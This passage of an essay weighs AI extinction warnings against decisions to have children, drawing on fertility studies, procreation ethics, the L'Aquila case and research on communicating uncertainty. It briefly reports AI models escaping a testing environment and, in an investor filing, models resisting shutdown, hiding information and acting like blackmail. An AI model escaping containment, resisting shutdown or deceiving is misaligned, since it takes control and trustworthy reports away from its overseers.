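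| Peters and colleagues, Germany | 6,730, with 1,476 first births | Worry about the environment | Rate 7% lower, possibly chance |

Few of the young people Hickman and colleagues surveyed in 2021 were old enough to be included in these results. They are now between about 21 and 30, so most of the births that could confirm or contradict their answers have not happened yet.

### Whether worry or childlessness comes first

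If childless people worry more about the climate than parents do, worry may have put them off having children. But parents may instead become less worried after a birth because they have less time to think about the future. People who never wanted children may also give the climate as their reason because relatives accept it more readily than "I don't want to".

To test whether the birth of a child changes parents' worries, Zoch and Kapelle (2025), in *From parenthood to planet care?*, used the German panel to follow people from two years before a birth to ten years after it. The birth had little effect on their concern about the environment and climate, although mothers and fathers changed in different ways, according to idw's *Does the birth of a child really change parents' environmental and climate concerns?* (2025). Peters and colleagues likewise attribute most of the difference between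 parents and childless people to lasting differences between individuals rather than to parenthood.

People may also cite the climate to explain a choice they had already made, and this is harder to rule out. Hamilton's 540 respondents were looking back, and some might have remained childless regardless of the climate. Ivanova and Balbo measured pessimism before any child was born, so a birth can't have caused it. But some of their participants may already have decided against children, and may have been more pessimistic about the next generation because they didn't expect to have children in it.

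The Dutch panel also records whether childless people expect to have children, and *Societal pessimism and trajectories of fertility expectations among Dutch non-parents* uses their answers to trace how those expectations change. Researchers could compare pessimists and optimists who started with the same expectation and see which group had more children. Without such earlier answers, they might not know that a man who blames Hubinger's post in a 2027 interview had already ruled out children in 2020.

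### Partners, jobs and housing

Having a partner matters far more to whether people have children than worry about the future does. In the Dutch panel, the odds of becoming a parent were about seven times higher for people who had a partner a year earlier. Moving from the most hopeful to the most pessimistic end of the pessimism scale would lower the odds by a factor of about three. In Britain, married people were 23 percentage points more likely to have a child within six years, a difference about eight times as large as that associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in environmentally friendly habits.

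Births also tend to fall when unemployment rises, mainly because people postpone having children, according to a review cited by Powdthavee and colleagues. Downturns rarely change how many children people eventually have. If fear of AI works in the same way, births could dip for a few years and then recover, but only if the fear eases while people are still young enough to have children.

Housing could create a link between pessimism and births even if neither caused the other. A couple who can't afford a second bedroom may put off having a child and also conclude that the next generation will have a hard life. All three panel studies took some account of income or satisfaction with finances, but none adjusted for what people paid for housing or how secure it was.

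Adjusting for other causes can also hide part of an effect. If gloom makes people slower to settle down with a partner, comparing only people who have partners leaves out that part of its effect. The Dutch estimate could be too low for this reason, or too high because of housing.

The causes are even harder to separate with AI, because a translator who postpones having a child may be worried about losing income to AI, about human extinction, or about both.

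### Why the kind of fear matters

Anxious people do not necessarily want fewer children. In *Latent profile analysis of fertility intention among women of reproductive age*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,973 Chinese women aged 20 to 49, surveyed in 2021, into three groups by how strongly they wanted and planned to have children. The women with the strongest intentions were the most anxious, averaging 6.4 out of 21 on the seven-item anxiety questionnaire that Jo recommends, compared with 4.2 and 4.4 in the other groups.

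After adjusting for other differences, Chen and colleagues list depression but not anxiety among the factors linked to strong intentions to have children. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so the analysis may have had trouble separating them. The women answered only once, so the study can't show whether the depression or the wish for a child came first. Some women may have become depressed because they wanted a child and didn't have one. The results give no sign that general anxiety discouraged women from having children.

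Fear about parenthood itself has a much clearer link to intentions to have children. *Enhancement or suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 979 Chinese students about social media posts on the pain of childbirth, the cost of education and bad parenting. Students who found these posts more frightening had weaker intentions to have children. The correlation was −0.47, so differences in fear accounted for about 22% of the variation in intentions.

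That correlation is partly due to how the questions were worded. Students rated statements including one that said social media descriptions of the cost made them "fear having children", and people who don't want children will agree with that more readily. The article also gives the same description and sample question for its measures of intentions and family pressure, so it is unclear exactly what the intention score covers. Xu and colleagues used a convenience sample. They also did not experimentally vary which posts students saw, so some students may have been reluctant to have children first and then paid more attention to frightening posts.

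The Polish study *Reproductive Intentions Affected by Perceptions of Climate Change and Attitudes toward Death* linked worry about the climate to weaker plans to have children, and anxiety about death to stronger ones, according to *The nexus between environmental concern and future childbearing aspirations among university students*. The link with death anxiety fits terror management theory. A warning of extinction from AI could provoke both fears, which might have opposite effects on plans to have children.

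Personal experience may strengthen the effect of climate fears. Hamilton cites a 2025 survey of Americans aged 16 to 24 in which 33% of those who had experienced extreme weather said climate change made them doubt whether they would have children, compared with 19% of those who had not. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, so most people know of it only from other people's descriptions.

The September warnings could badly frighten a reader without making her think about her own plans for children. The worried mothers in online forums explicitly connected the warnings to having children. A childless woman may find those discussions more relevant to her decision than a researcher's estimate of the odds of extinction.

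## Is a risk of extinction a reason not to have children?

Suppose the 32-year-old woman reads Hubinger's post and gives up the child she had planned. The post has harmed her only if it misled her about the danger, or if staying childless is a poor response to a danger of that size. Otherwise, it helped her decide well. Waiting to see whether humanity survives until 2036 wouldn't settle the matter, because with a 10% risk humanity would probably survive even if she was right to take the risk seriously.

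Her reasoning might go like this:

1. A child born now may die young, because AI may kill everyone.
2. A life cut short is bad for the child.
3. Nobody should create a life that is likely to go badly.

She concludes that she should not have a child now.

### How long the child could expect to live

Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within ten years at 10%. If the catastrophe is equally likely at any point in the decade, a child who dies in it will have lived five years on average. If a child who escapes it lives to 80, the expected lifespan is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 80, or 72.5 years. With a 50% risk it is 42.5 years. Both figures are much lower if the danger continues at the same rate for the whole 80 years.

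| Risk per decade | Expected lifespan if the danger ends after ten years | Expected lifespan if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.5 years | 54 years |
| 50% | 42.5 years | 14 years |

Life expectancy is about 73 years worldwide today, and it was about 41 in England in 1841. Few people think parents in either setting wrong their children by having them, although Victorian couples had far less control over whether they had children. These figures are also averages, which don't show how uneven the risk is. If the risk of extinction is 10% over the next decade and zero afterwards, a child born now has a 90% chance of living to 80 and a 10% chance of dying before her tenth birthday.

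The calculation also leaves out what AI might do for a child who survives. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise (2024) lists "post-scarcity utopia" among the futures her own children may face, alongside war, pandemics and mass death. If there were also a 10% chance that AI would let the child live to 155, the child's expected lifespan would return to 80 years.

*Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for heavily discounting speculation about future technology, since even carefully planned randomised trials often fail to replicate. That is a good reason not to treat the 10% estimate as a measurement, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, because an unreliable estimate can also be too low. In *Mourning a life without AI*, Nikola Jurković, the Harvard graduate who questioned the value of long degrees,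 writes that he thinks it "pretty likely" that humanity does not survive.

### A short life compared with no life

The second premise makes the wrong comparison. Dying at five is terrible for a child who could have lived to 80, but if the catastrophe is coming, the woman can't choose the longer life for her child, who will either live for five years or never exist.

Wise thinks a short life is clearly better than none if it is reasonably happy. In her view, most children are having "a pretty good time overall" from about the age of one, so even another five or ten years would be well worth having. When she and her husband asked their older children, they said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. She also describes a friend whose parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether they could have a child despite the risk of nuclear war, and the priest said yes.

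Neither story is strong evidence, because only people who were born can be asked whether they are glad of it, and Wise's children have had happy lives so far. One reader questioned whether parents can count on happiness and wondered what survivors of the atomic bombings and their children would say.

The claim that life is better *for the child* than never existing also faces a difficulty. Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* sets out an argument that someone can be worse off only by comparison with another state she could have been in, and that non-existence is not a state anyone can be in. If so, being born can't make a child worse off, and by the same reasoning it can't make her better off, so the argument rules out Wise's claim as well as her opponents'.

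In *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) thought one could defend either the view that causing someone to exist can benefit that person or the view that it can't. On both views, a life worth living is not worse for the person than never existing. A prospective parent therefore can't object to having a child on the ground that a short, happy life would be worse for the child than no life.

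A parent might still wrong a child without making her worse off. A 12-year-old girl who was told that her parents never expected her to grow up might feel that they had played a cruel trick on her. This is a serious complaint against parents who were almost certain of catastrophe and had a child without thinking about what they would say to her. It is much weaker against parents who believed Hubinger, since they expected her to grow up and were probably right.

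### The chance of a miserable life

The third premise is most convincing when a life would be full of suffering. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz proposes that creating someone is acceptable when her life would be worth continuing and wrong when it would not. Most happy five-year-olds have lives worth continuing, even if they will die at six, so creating them would be acceptable by this standard.

Wise assumes that the worst outcome is death and not "some kind of dystopia or torture scenario". She admits that she hasn't thought the alternative through and advises anyone who is undecided to think about it more. A child could live for decades in a world where people use AI to oppress, hurt and kill one another, which Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, fears more than extinction.

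Suppose Hubinger's 10% is made up of a 9% chance that everyone dies quickly and a 1% chance that the child lives for 80 miserable years. On average, the child can then expect 0.8 miserable years and about 72 good ones. The two would balance only if each miserable year were about 90 times as bad as an ordinary year is good. Most hardship is nowhere near that bad, though prolonged torture might be. The result depends heavily on the 1% figure, for which there is even less evidence than for the chance of extinction.

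Many philosophers would object to adding up good and bad years in this way, because they think people have a duty not to create someone who would be miserable but no duty to create someone who would be happy. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, calls this the asymmetry of procreational duties. It explains why the woman does nothing wrong if she stays childless, however happy her child would have been.

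Taken strictly, the asymmetry seems to rule out having any child. Any child might turn out miserable, and if her possible happiness gives no reason to create her, nothing outweighs that risk. Elizabeth Harman avoids this result by holding that people have strong reasons not to cause suffering and weaker reasons to cause happiness. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, doubts that there is even a weak reason to create happy people, and points out that giving decades of happiness to someone who already exists seems far more important than creating a person who would enjoy as many. Harman's version at least lets the woman weigh a small risk of misery against a large chance of a good life, as most parents do.

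### Benatar's case against having any children

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, goes further and argues that coming into existence is always a harm. The view that people should not have children is called antinatalism. His main argument rests on four claims:

- the presence of pain is bad
- the presence of pleasure is good
- the absence of pain is good, even if nobody is there to enjoy it
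- the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it

If a child is never born, the absence of her pain is an advantage over her existence. The absence of her pleasure is not a disadvantage, because nobody misses it. Existing is therefore worse than never being born with respect to pain and no better with respect to pleasure, however good her life would have been.

Benatar defends the four claims by arguing that they explain common judgments. It sounds odd to have a child for the child's own sake, but natural to avoid having one because she would suffer. People are sad about suffering in distant countries, but they don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. He thinks most people accept his asymmetry until they see what it implies.

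Hubinger's estimate makes little difference to someone who accepts this argument. The argument implies that even a child certain to live to 80 would be harmed by being born, so the woman had the same reason to stay childless before she read the post. If she rejects the argument for ordinary lives, she can't consistently apply it only to lives at risk from AI.

Draper accepts all four claims but rejects the conclusion. Draper holds that a person's pain is bad whether or not she ever exists, while her pleasure has value only if she exists at some time. Suppose Jane's life would contain some pain and far more pleasure. Her life is better than never existing by the values that apply if she exists. But never existing is better by the values that apply if she doesn't, because her pleasure then has no value and her pain is still bad. Draper sees no reason to prefer one set of values to the other,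 and concludes that the two outcomes can't be ranked.

Benatar's result follows if one counts only the values that apply in both cases. Draper rejects that method because it implies that a very good life is worse than none. Benatar has accepted this implication for years, so this objection won't persuade him. But Draper's argument lets others accept Benatar's asymmetry without becoming antinatalists. The argument should also apply to a child who dies at five. If her happiness far outweighed her suffering, her life would be neither better nor worse for her than never existing.

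### Waiting for a safer time

Even if having a child is permissible, the woman might think she should wait for the child's sake. Parfit's best-known example seems to support her. A girl of 14 chooses to have a child and gives him a bad start in life, though his life is still worth living. Most people think she should have waited. But if she had conceived even a month later, a different sperm and egg would have produced a different child. Her son would never have existed, so her decision was not worse for him. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

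He suggested comparing the possible children instead of complaining on the son's behalf. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. On this view, the girl should have waited because a later child would probably have had a better life.

This principle doesn't support the same advice for our 32-year-old. Suppose she waits ten years for the danger to pass. If there is no catastrophe, a child born now or later could live to 80. If there is one, a child born now dies young and the later child is never born. Waiting doesn't replace a short life with a long one in either case. Parfit said that his principle does not apply to choices that change the number of people, as hers does in the second case. She still has to ask whether a short life is worse than none.

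In *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, the philosopher Clark Wolf (2009) disputes the claim that a later child must be a different person. He argues that the criteria for being the same person in other circumstances are too vague for such fine distinctions, so the same child could have been born later. If he is right, the 14-year-old may have harmed her son after all. His argument makes no difference in the case of extinction, because no child would be born after the catastrophe. It could matter for a temporary disaster that people survive, such as a war or a famine.

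Parfit's discussion may also help the parents Shammas described, who were interviewed after the September warnings, if they feel guilty about the children they already have. He thought a mother could accept that it would have been better to wait without having to regret her child. He wrote that if she loves her child, it is not irrational for her to be glad she had him.

### What waiting costs

A woman who waits for the danger to pass may no longer be able to have a child. Dik Habbema and colleagues calculated in 2015 that couples who want a 90% chance of having one child without IVF need to start trying by the time the woman is 32. If they start when she is 41, the chance is about 50%.

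The table below uses those two figures for a woman who either tries to conceive now or waits about ten years. It assumes that the danger ends after ten years and that a child conceived now is born before any catastrophe.

| Risk within ten years | Choice | Child who lives to 80 | Child who dies young | No child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Try now | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | Wait | 45% | 0% | 55% |
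| 50% | Try now | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 50% | Wait | 25% | 0% | 75% |

If she believes Hubinger, waiting removes a 9% chance of having a child who dies young, but it also lowers her chance of having one who grows old by 36 percentage points. Waiting is then better only if she thinks the short life would be more than four times as bad as the long life would be good. At a 50% risk, waiting is better if the short life would be even half as bad as the long one would be good. If she agrees with Wise that a short, happy life is a good thing, she has no reason to wait for the child's sake at either level of risk.

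A shorter wait reduces a woman's chance of having a child by less. Habbema estimates that chance at about 75% if she starts trying at 37, and frozen eggs may improve her chances later. But waiting five years helps only if she knows much more about the danger by the end, and repeated postponements could still leave her childless.

### The parents' own reasons

Most people don't have children purely for the child's benefit, so that needn't be the only consideration in deciding against it. Mowshowitz, who advised worried readers to keep saving, considers it very likely that advanced AI would wipe out everything of value, yet he tells them to have children. He thinks children make life better "even if the world then ends", and says he would rather exist for a while than not at all. Someone who gives up parenthood because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong may be unable to make up for the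 loss.

Jeff Kaufman, who is married to Wise, takes a similar view of most personal plans in *Personal AI Planning* (2024). He reasons that if AI makes everyone rich or kills everyone, it will hardly matter how he saved or what he taught his children. His choices matter most if AI turns out to be no bigger than the internet, so he mostly plans for that. This reasoning works well for solar panels and pensions but is less convincing for having a child, which matters to the parents and the child even if everyone dies ten years later.

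Kaufman does list having children among the few plans people might change, and he thinks they could reasonably move it in either direction. A couple who mainly look forward to grandchildren or to seeing a child grow up have more to lose from a catastrophe than a couple who love small children. Waiting might bring more money, or medical techniques that give later children an advantage. But he would also ask himself, "what if I never got to be a parent"?

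Grief and fear can also be good reasons not to have a child. Some people who expect an AI catastrophe say they couldn't bear to love a child they were powerless to protect. Philosophical arguments about whether the child would be worse off don't rebut this reason, because it concerns the parents' own suffering. A woman who already lies awake worrying about AI might find that a baby gives her something happier to think about, or that she now fears for the child as well as herself. She may know herself well enough to guess which, but it would be sensible to seek help with the anxiety before making a permanent decision because of it.

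People who work on AI risk also have to consider the time that children take. Wise doubts that parenthood makes people more productive, and doubts it especially for mothers. She thinks someone can reasonably put this work ahead of having a family, or put a family first even if the work suffers. But she believes it would damage the field if people treated childlessness as proof of dedication. Mowshowitz is less worried about lost time because, he argues, nobody can do creative work all day. He would consider an exception for only "a very small number" of people.

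AI company leaders have been encouraging too. Most said yes when co-directors Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell asked them for their documentary whether it was still safe to have children, Lee reported for DigitalToday. "I think it's a great time to have a kid," said Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as quoted in Briefly's *AI industry's biggest names have thoughts on whether you should have kids*. Her answer is weak evidence about the risk, because an executive who advised against having children would be condemning her own company's work.

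For other people, AI is only one worry among many. In *Maybe Baby*, Oliver (2026) describes a couple who would be happy never to have grandchildren because of war, pandemics, climate change, AI and the price of housing. He asked whether they really thought the future would be worse than the Black Death or the Second World War. The comparison is less reassuring about extinction, since those disasters left survivors who could rebuild. But Oliver has also noticed that people who say the future is too risky sometimes turn out to have a more personal reason, such as an unhappy childhood they are afraid of repeating. They might still not want a child even if AI posed no risk.

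## The ethics of warning the public

If the 32-year-old woman decides not to have the child she had planned because of Hubinger's post, he may bear part of the responsibility. He told millions of strangers that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing them all within a decade, and he could have kept the estimate to himself, though he didn't advise anyone to stay childless. Whether he was right to publish it depends on what people are entitled to know, what good the warning could do, and how he worded it.

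### The case for speaking out

The argument for warning the public has three premises:

1. People have a claim to information that bears on their lives.
2. People who work at AI companies have such information, and the public does not.
3. Public pressure can reduce the danger.

The first premise is most convincing when somebody else is creating the danger. A passenger who hears of a one-in-ten chance of a crash can refuse to board, but nobody can opt out of a world that contains superintelligence, so a warning about AI is less useful to each listener. People may have a stronger claim to hear that warning, though, because they can refuse the risk only through politics.

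On the second premise, Hubinger's post disclosed that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, a fact about the company that outsiders had little means of checking. The 10% is his own judgement, and an outsider who had read the same research might make a better one. Insiders' duty to disclose is therefore clearest for facts such as test results, accidents and missing plans. Fortune (2026) describes an example from July, when two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

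The third premise is the hardest to establish. After the September posts, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators on AI's dangers. The briefing might not lead to a law, and a law might not make anyone safer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that if the United States paused, China might not. In the same article, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is more hopeful. He thinks the underlying risk is "pretty high" but expects that people will be more likely to rally against it as it grows. If he is right, a warning that helps prevent a disaster will look like a false alarm afterwards.

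Warnings can also attract people to the technology. Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Amodei was already discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Amodei later co-founded one of the companies now trying to build superintelligence.

### Guesswork, helplessness and distress

Some critics think the warnings have no basis. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous". He complains that people who predict extinction never explain how it would happen and, when pressed, say a powerful enough AI would work it out. He also criticises a report by RAND, an American research institute. Its researchers could not show in any of their scenarios that AI was definitely an extinction threat, but they wrote that they could not rule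 it out. Hamiel argues that nobody ever rules out destruction, and that this makes a remote possibility start to sound likely.

Researchers made similar complaints about the 2023 survey of their field, in which the median estimate was 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part because the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" without specifying a mechanism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part. He doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully, and would rather see money spent on assessing each risk properly.

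The critics are right that nobody has measured the risk, but a lack of good estimates doesn't make it small. Hamiel offers no model or record of past cases to support his own view that the probability is minuscule. People can also expect an outcome without knowing how it will come about, just as a beginner can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat her. This comparison assumes that AI will become that much more capable than people, which Hamiel also doubts. His objection is a good reason for Hubinger to explain what his number is based on, but a weaker reason for him to say nothing, since readers can discount a guess if he is frank that it is one.

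Another objection is that insiders should brief officials in private and leave everyone else alone, because most listeners can do so little. But officials can ignore private briefings more easily, and politicians pay more attention to dangers their voters raise. People may also want information they can't use to protect themselves. A patient with an incurable illness may want to know so she can decide how to spend her time. Someone who believes Hubinger might visit a brother overseas this year instead of waiting until she retires.

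The objection about distress is that listeners will certainly suffer, while any benefit is speculative. Nobody has measured how much distress the AI warnings caused, and the emotional effects of *The Day After* were mostly short-lived as far as researchers could tell. The possible benefit is also enormous. Suppose 50 million people see a warning and one in ten sleeps badly for a week. That comes to about 96,000 years of bad sleep. If everyone alive has 40 years left on average, extinction would take away about 320 billion years of life. Even if a week of bad sleep were as bad as losing a week of life, the warning would need to lower the chance of extinction by only about three in ten million to make up for it.

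This calculation would justify exaggerated warnings as readily as honest ones. Harold Camping could have used it to defend his billboards. It also leaves out the harm to people who give up having children or give up their savings. Above all, it assumes that warnings make extinction less likely. If they make it slightly more likely, by drawing money into AI or speeding up a race with China, the same enormous numbers are a reason not to warn people. The calculation does show that distress alone is a weak objection to a warning that has a realistic chance of helping.

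### The charge of fear marketing

Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. According to Axios, many people took the post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls extinction a story the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

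Alexander answers the charge that the warnings are financially motivated with evidence about who is worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Amodei was worried before his company existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so a financial interest doesn't always lead people to predict doom.

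This is strong evidence that many of the people giving warnings believe them. The survey is less decisive than it looks, because researchers who are keen to be heard may be more likely to answer, as Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suggested about the earlier survey. Alexander's argument also weakens the second premise of the case for warning, because if academics outside the companies are just as worried, the insiders' estimates may not rely on secret knowledge.

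A sincere warning can still help to sell the product, so sincerity doesn't answer every version of the charge. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings promote AI whether or not the speakers intend it, because customers will assume that a system capable of wiping out civilisation can also handle their email. On this view, Coxon could be sincere, have given up his shares, and still have raised the value of the company he left.

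The evidence on whether he did is mixed. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reported two days after his thread that talk of an apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish", meaning investors took it as a good sign. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* said Hubinger's post might complicate the share sale. Both could be true, since some investors want a powerful product and others fear the regulation that might follow.

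*Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Anthropic later included a warning in the document it prepared for investors. The document mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that have resisted being shut down, hidden information and acted in ways resembling blackmail. The passage is poor evidence of either marketing or deep conviction, because American companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and their lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of.

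Readers can't check Hubinger's estimate, so they have to decide how far to trust him. His interests matter to that decision, though they don't determine whether his warning is true. He should say that he works for Anthropic and whether he owns any of it. That would answer a suspicion of concealment, but not Serazio's complaint, which is about the effect of the warnings. Jacobin also argues that the warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in their experiments, at least among individual readers.

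### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

A wrong forecast can harm people whether it frightens or comforts them. By March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting larger ones from measurements of radon gas, a method scientists considered unproven. At least two of his predictions were false alarms, and some people had left their homes because of them. Giuliani told Hall (2011, *At Fault?*) that on 30 March officials cited him for causing public alarm and forbade him from making further statements.

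The next day the government held a meeting of its expert commission on major risks in L'Aquila. *Lessons of L’Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) quotes a telephone call, recorded by investigators, in which Guido Bertolaso, the head of civil protection, told a local official that the experts were coming because "we want to reassure the public". According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said at the meeting that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but could not be totally excluded.

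Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, gave the public a much more comforting message. He told television reporters that there was "no danger" because the tremors were releasing energy. He wasn't a seismologist, and the claim was wrong. When a journalist asked whether people should have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a local red.

On the night of 5 April a stronger tremor frightened the city. When Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, was a child, his father took the family outside whenever the ground shook. Vittorini's own nine-year-old daughter was terrified that night, but he remembered the official assurances and persuaded his family to stay in. A few hours later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people, including his wife and daughter, and destroyed the family's building.

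Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. More than 5,000 scientists signed a letter in their defence, and many described the case as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake. The prosecutor said he knew that nobody could have predicted it. He accused the commission of assessing the danger badly and giving people incomplete and contradictory information. He identified 29 people who had died because they stayed indoors when they would otherwise have gone out.

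| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | Trial court in L'Aquila | All seven guilty, six years in prison each |
| November 2014 | Appeal court | Six scientists cleared, De Bernardinis's sentence cut to two years |
| November 2015 | Supreme Court | Both outcomes upheld |
| September 2016 | Separate trial | Bertolaso acquitted |

According to Physics World, the trial judge wrote that the defendants had taken an uncritical part in a "media operation". On appeal, the scientists' lawyers argued that their clients had given correct opinions and weren't responsible for what De Bernardinis told reporters, and that nobody had proved the meeting changed what residents did. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the appeal judges convicted De Bernardinis over 13 of the 29 deaths and acquitted him over the other 16. INGV's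 *Verdict of the Supreme Court* confirms that the six scientists were definitively cleared. De Bernardinis's conviction stood, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). ANSA (2016) reports that Bertolaso, whom prosecutors had accused of giving unwarranted assurances, was acquitted.

An honest statement would have been hard to write. Jordan estimates that the chance of a large earthquake had risen perhaps a hundredfold but was still low. An Italian study of earlier swarms had found that about 2% of medium-sized shocks were followed by a major one, so an order to evacuate would almost certainly have been a false alarm. Jordan thinks the authorities went wrong by trying to answer yes or no when people asked whether a big earthquake was coming. They could have said that the danger was higher than usual but still small, and reminded people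 how to protect themselves, and Vittorini could then have followed his father's rule.

The same mistake is possible with AI. A critic who tells readers that extinction is preposterous, or an executive who says it's a great time to have a child, is offering much firmer reassurance than the evidence supports. But the comparison with L'Aquila is limited, because residents there had a simple precaution that worked, sleeping in the car. People have no similar precaution against AI to give up, though false reassurance could persuade them not to bother with politics. The Italian seismologists could also calculate from records of earlier swarms, while Hubinger has no past cases of superintelligence to calculate from.

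### Softening an estimate for the listener's own good

Coxon wrote that many people in the industry speak more guardedly to the press than in private. Some may be afraid of their employer or of looking foolish, and others may think the public couldn't cope. Only the last group would be acting paternalistically, which means limiting what other people can know or do, for their own good, without asking them.

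Suppose Hubinger believed the chance of extinction was 10% but told reporters it was "tiny". He would be deceiving them, and his kind intentions wouldn't help a reader who relied on his word when deciding how to vote. If he declined to give a figure, he would mislead nobody. Most people have no duty to tell strangers their fears, but Hubinger is more like an engineer at a chemical plant, who has a duty to warn the neighbours because her employer is creating the danger.

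Doctors have long argued about whether to tell patients about risks that they can't quantify. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* accepts that people dislike uncertainty but argues that more may be at stake than "some unpleasantness in the short term". It adds that uncertain information needn't leave a person uncertain about what to do. A patient who learns that a drug has somewhere between a 10% and a 70% chance of easing her pain may still be sure that she wants it. Similarly, a woman could learn that experts put the risk of extinction anywhere from almost nothing to 70% and remain sure that she wants a child.

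A speaker can also withhold his estimate of the risk because he thinks it is worthless. That isn't paternalism, because he isn't protecting anyone from the truth. To be consistent, he should say that he doesn't know the risk rather than that everything is fine.

Openness about the risk is compatible with sparing people who would rather not hear about it. Someone whose parent has Huntington's disease can decline the test for the gene, and doctors respect that. Readers of a post on X don't get that choice, because they see the number before they can decide whether they want to. Hubinger couldn't have asked millions of people for permission, but someone talking to a friend at dinner can ask first, and usually should.

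### What happens to trust when experts admit uncertainty

Experts sometimes leave out their uncertainty because they fear that people will stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

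People who saw the range trusted the number almost as much as those who saw the figure alone. Their average ratings were 4.31 and 4.52 out of seven, compared with 3.51 among people who read the vague sentence. Across the first four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and barely affected trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw different versions of a real article, and those who saw a range trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

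These were all facts about the past or present, whereas p(doom) is a forecast. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) came closer by testing a forecast in a British experiment during the first months of COVID-19. Some of the 2,309 participants read a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 made no significant difference to how trustworthy they found the number or its source. Saying only that the number was uncertain made it seem less trustworthy. In a larger study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, saying only that a number was uncertain slightly lowered trust in the source as well.

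The wider research doesn't all agree on how giving a range affects trust. Kerr and colleagues cite one COVID-19 study in which giving a range for future deaths reduced general trust in scientists. They also cite a vaccine experiment in which people who had first seen a single figure lost more trust in the speaker when new evidence contradicted it than people who had first seen a range. This difference would matter to Hubinger, who will almost certainly change his estimate at some point.

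A study of sea-level rise suggests that warnings about AI could reduce trust in scientists if they acknowledge that the effects are unpredictable. *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that researchers gave 1,174 Americans a forecast of about four feet of sea-level rise over the next century. When they added a best case of one foot and a worst case of seven, the share of people with high trust in scientists rose by 7.9 percentage points. But when they also said that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways, that share fell to 4.9 points below its level among people who had read only the single figure.

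An honest speaker on AI has to add this kind of unwelcome caveat. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes uncertainty about a number from uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it. The range from a COVID-19 model describes the first kind, but with p(doom) the second is much larger. If Hubinger gave only a range of 5% to 20%, readers might assume it came from a calculation, though nobody has done one. Adding that it was all guesswork would probably make them trust the figure less.

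A speaker should want readers to trust a guess as much as it deserves, so losing some trust isn't necessarily a failure, even if experiments that measure trust can make it look like one. People don't always manage this without help. In one experiment with unemployment figures, doubling the width of the range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the figure was. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety agency, concludes that research still hasn't established how best to explain uncertainty to non-scientists.

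### How to word a warning

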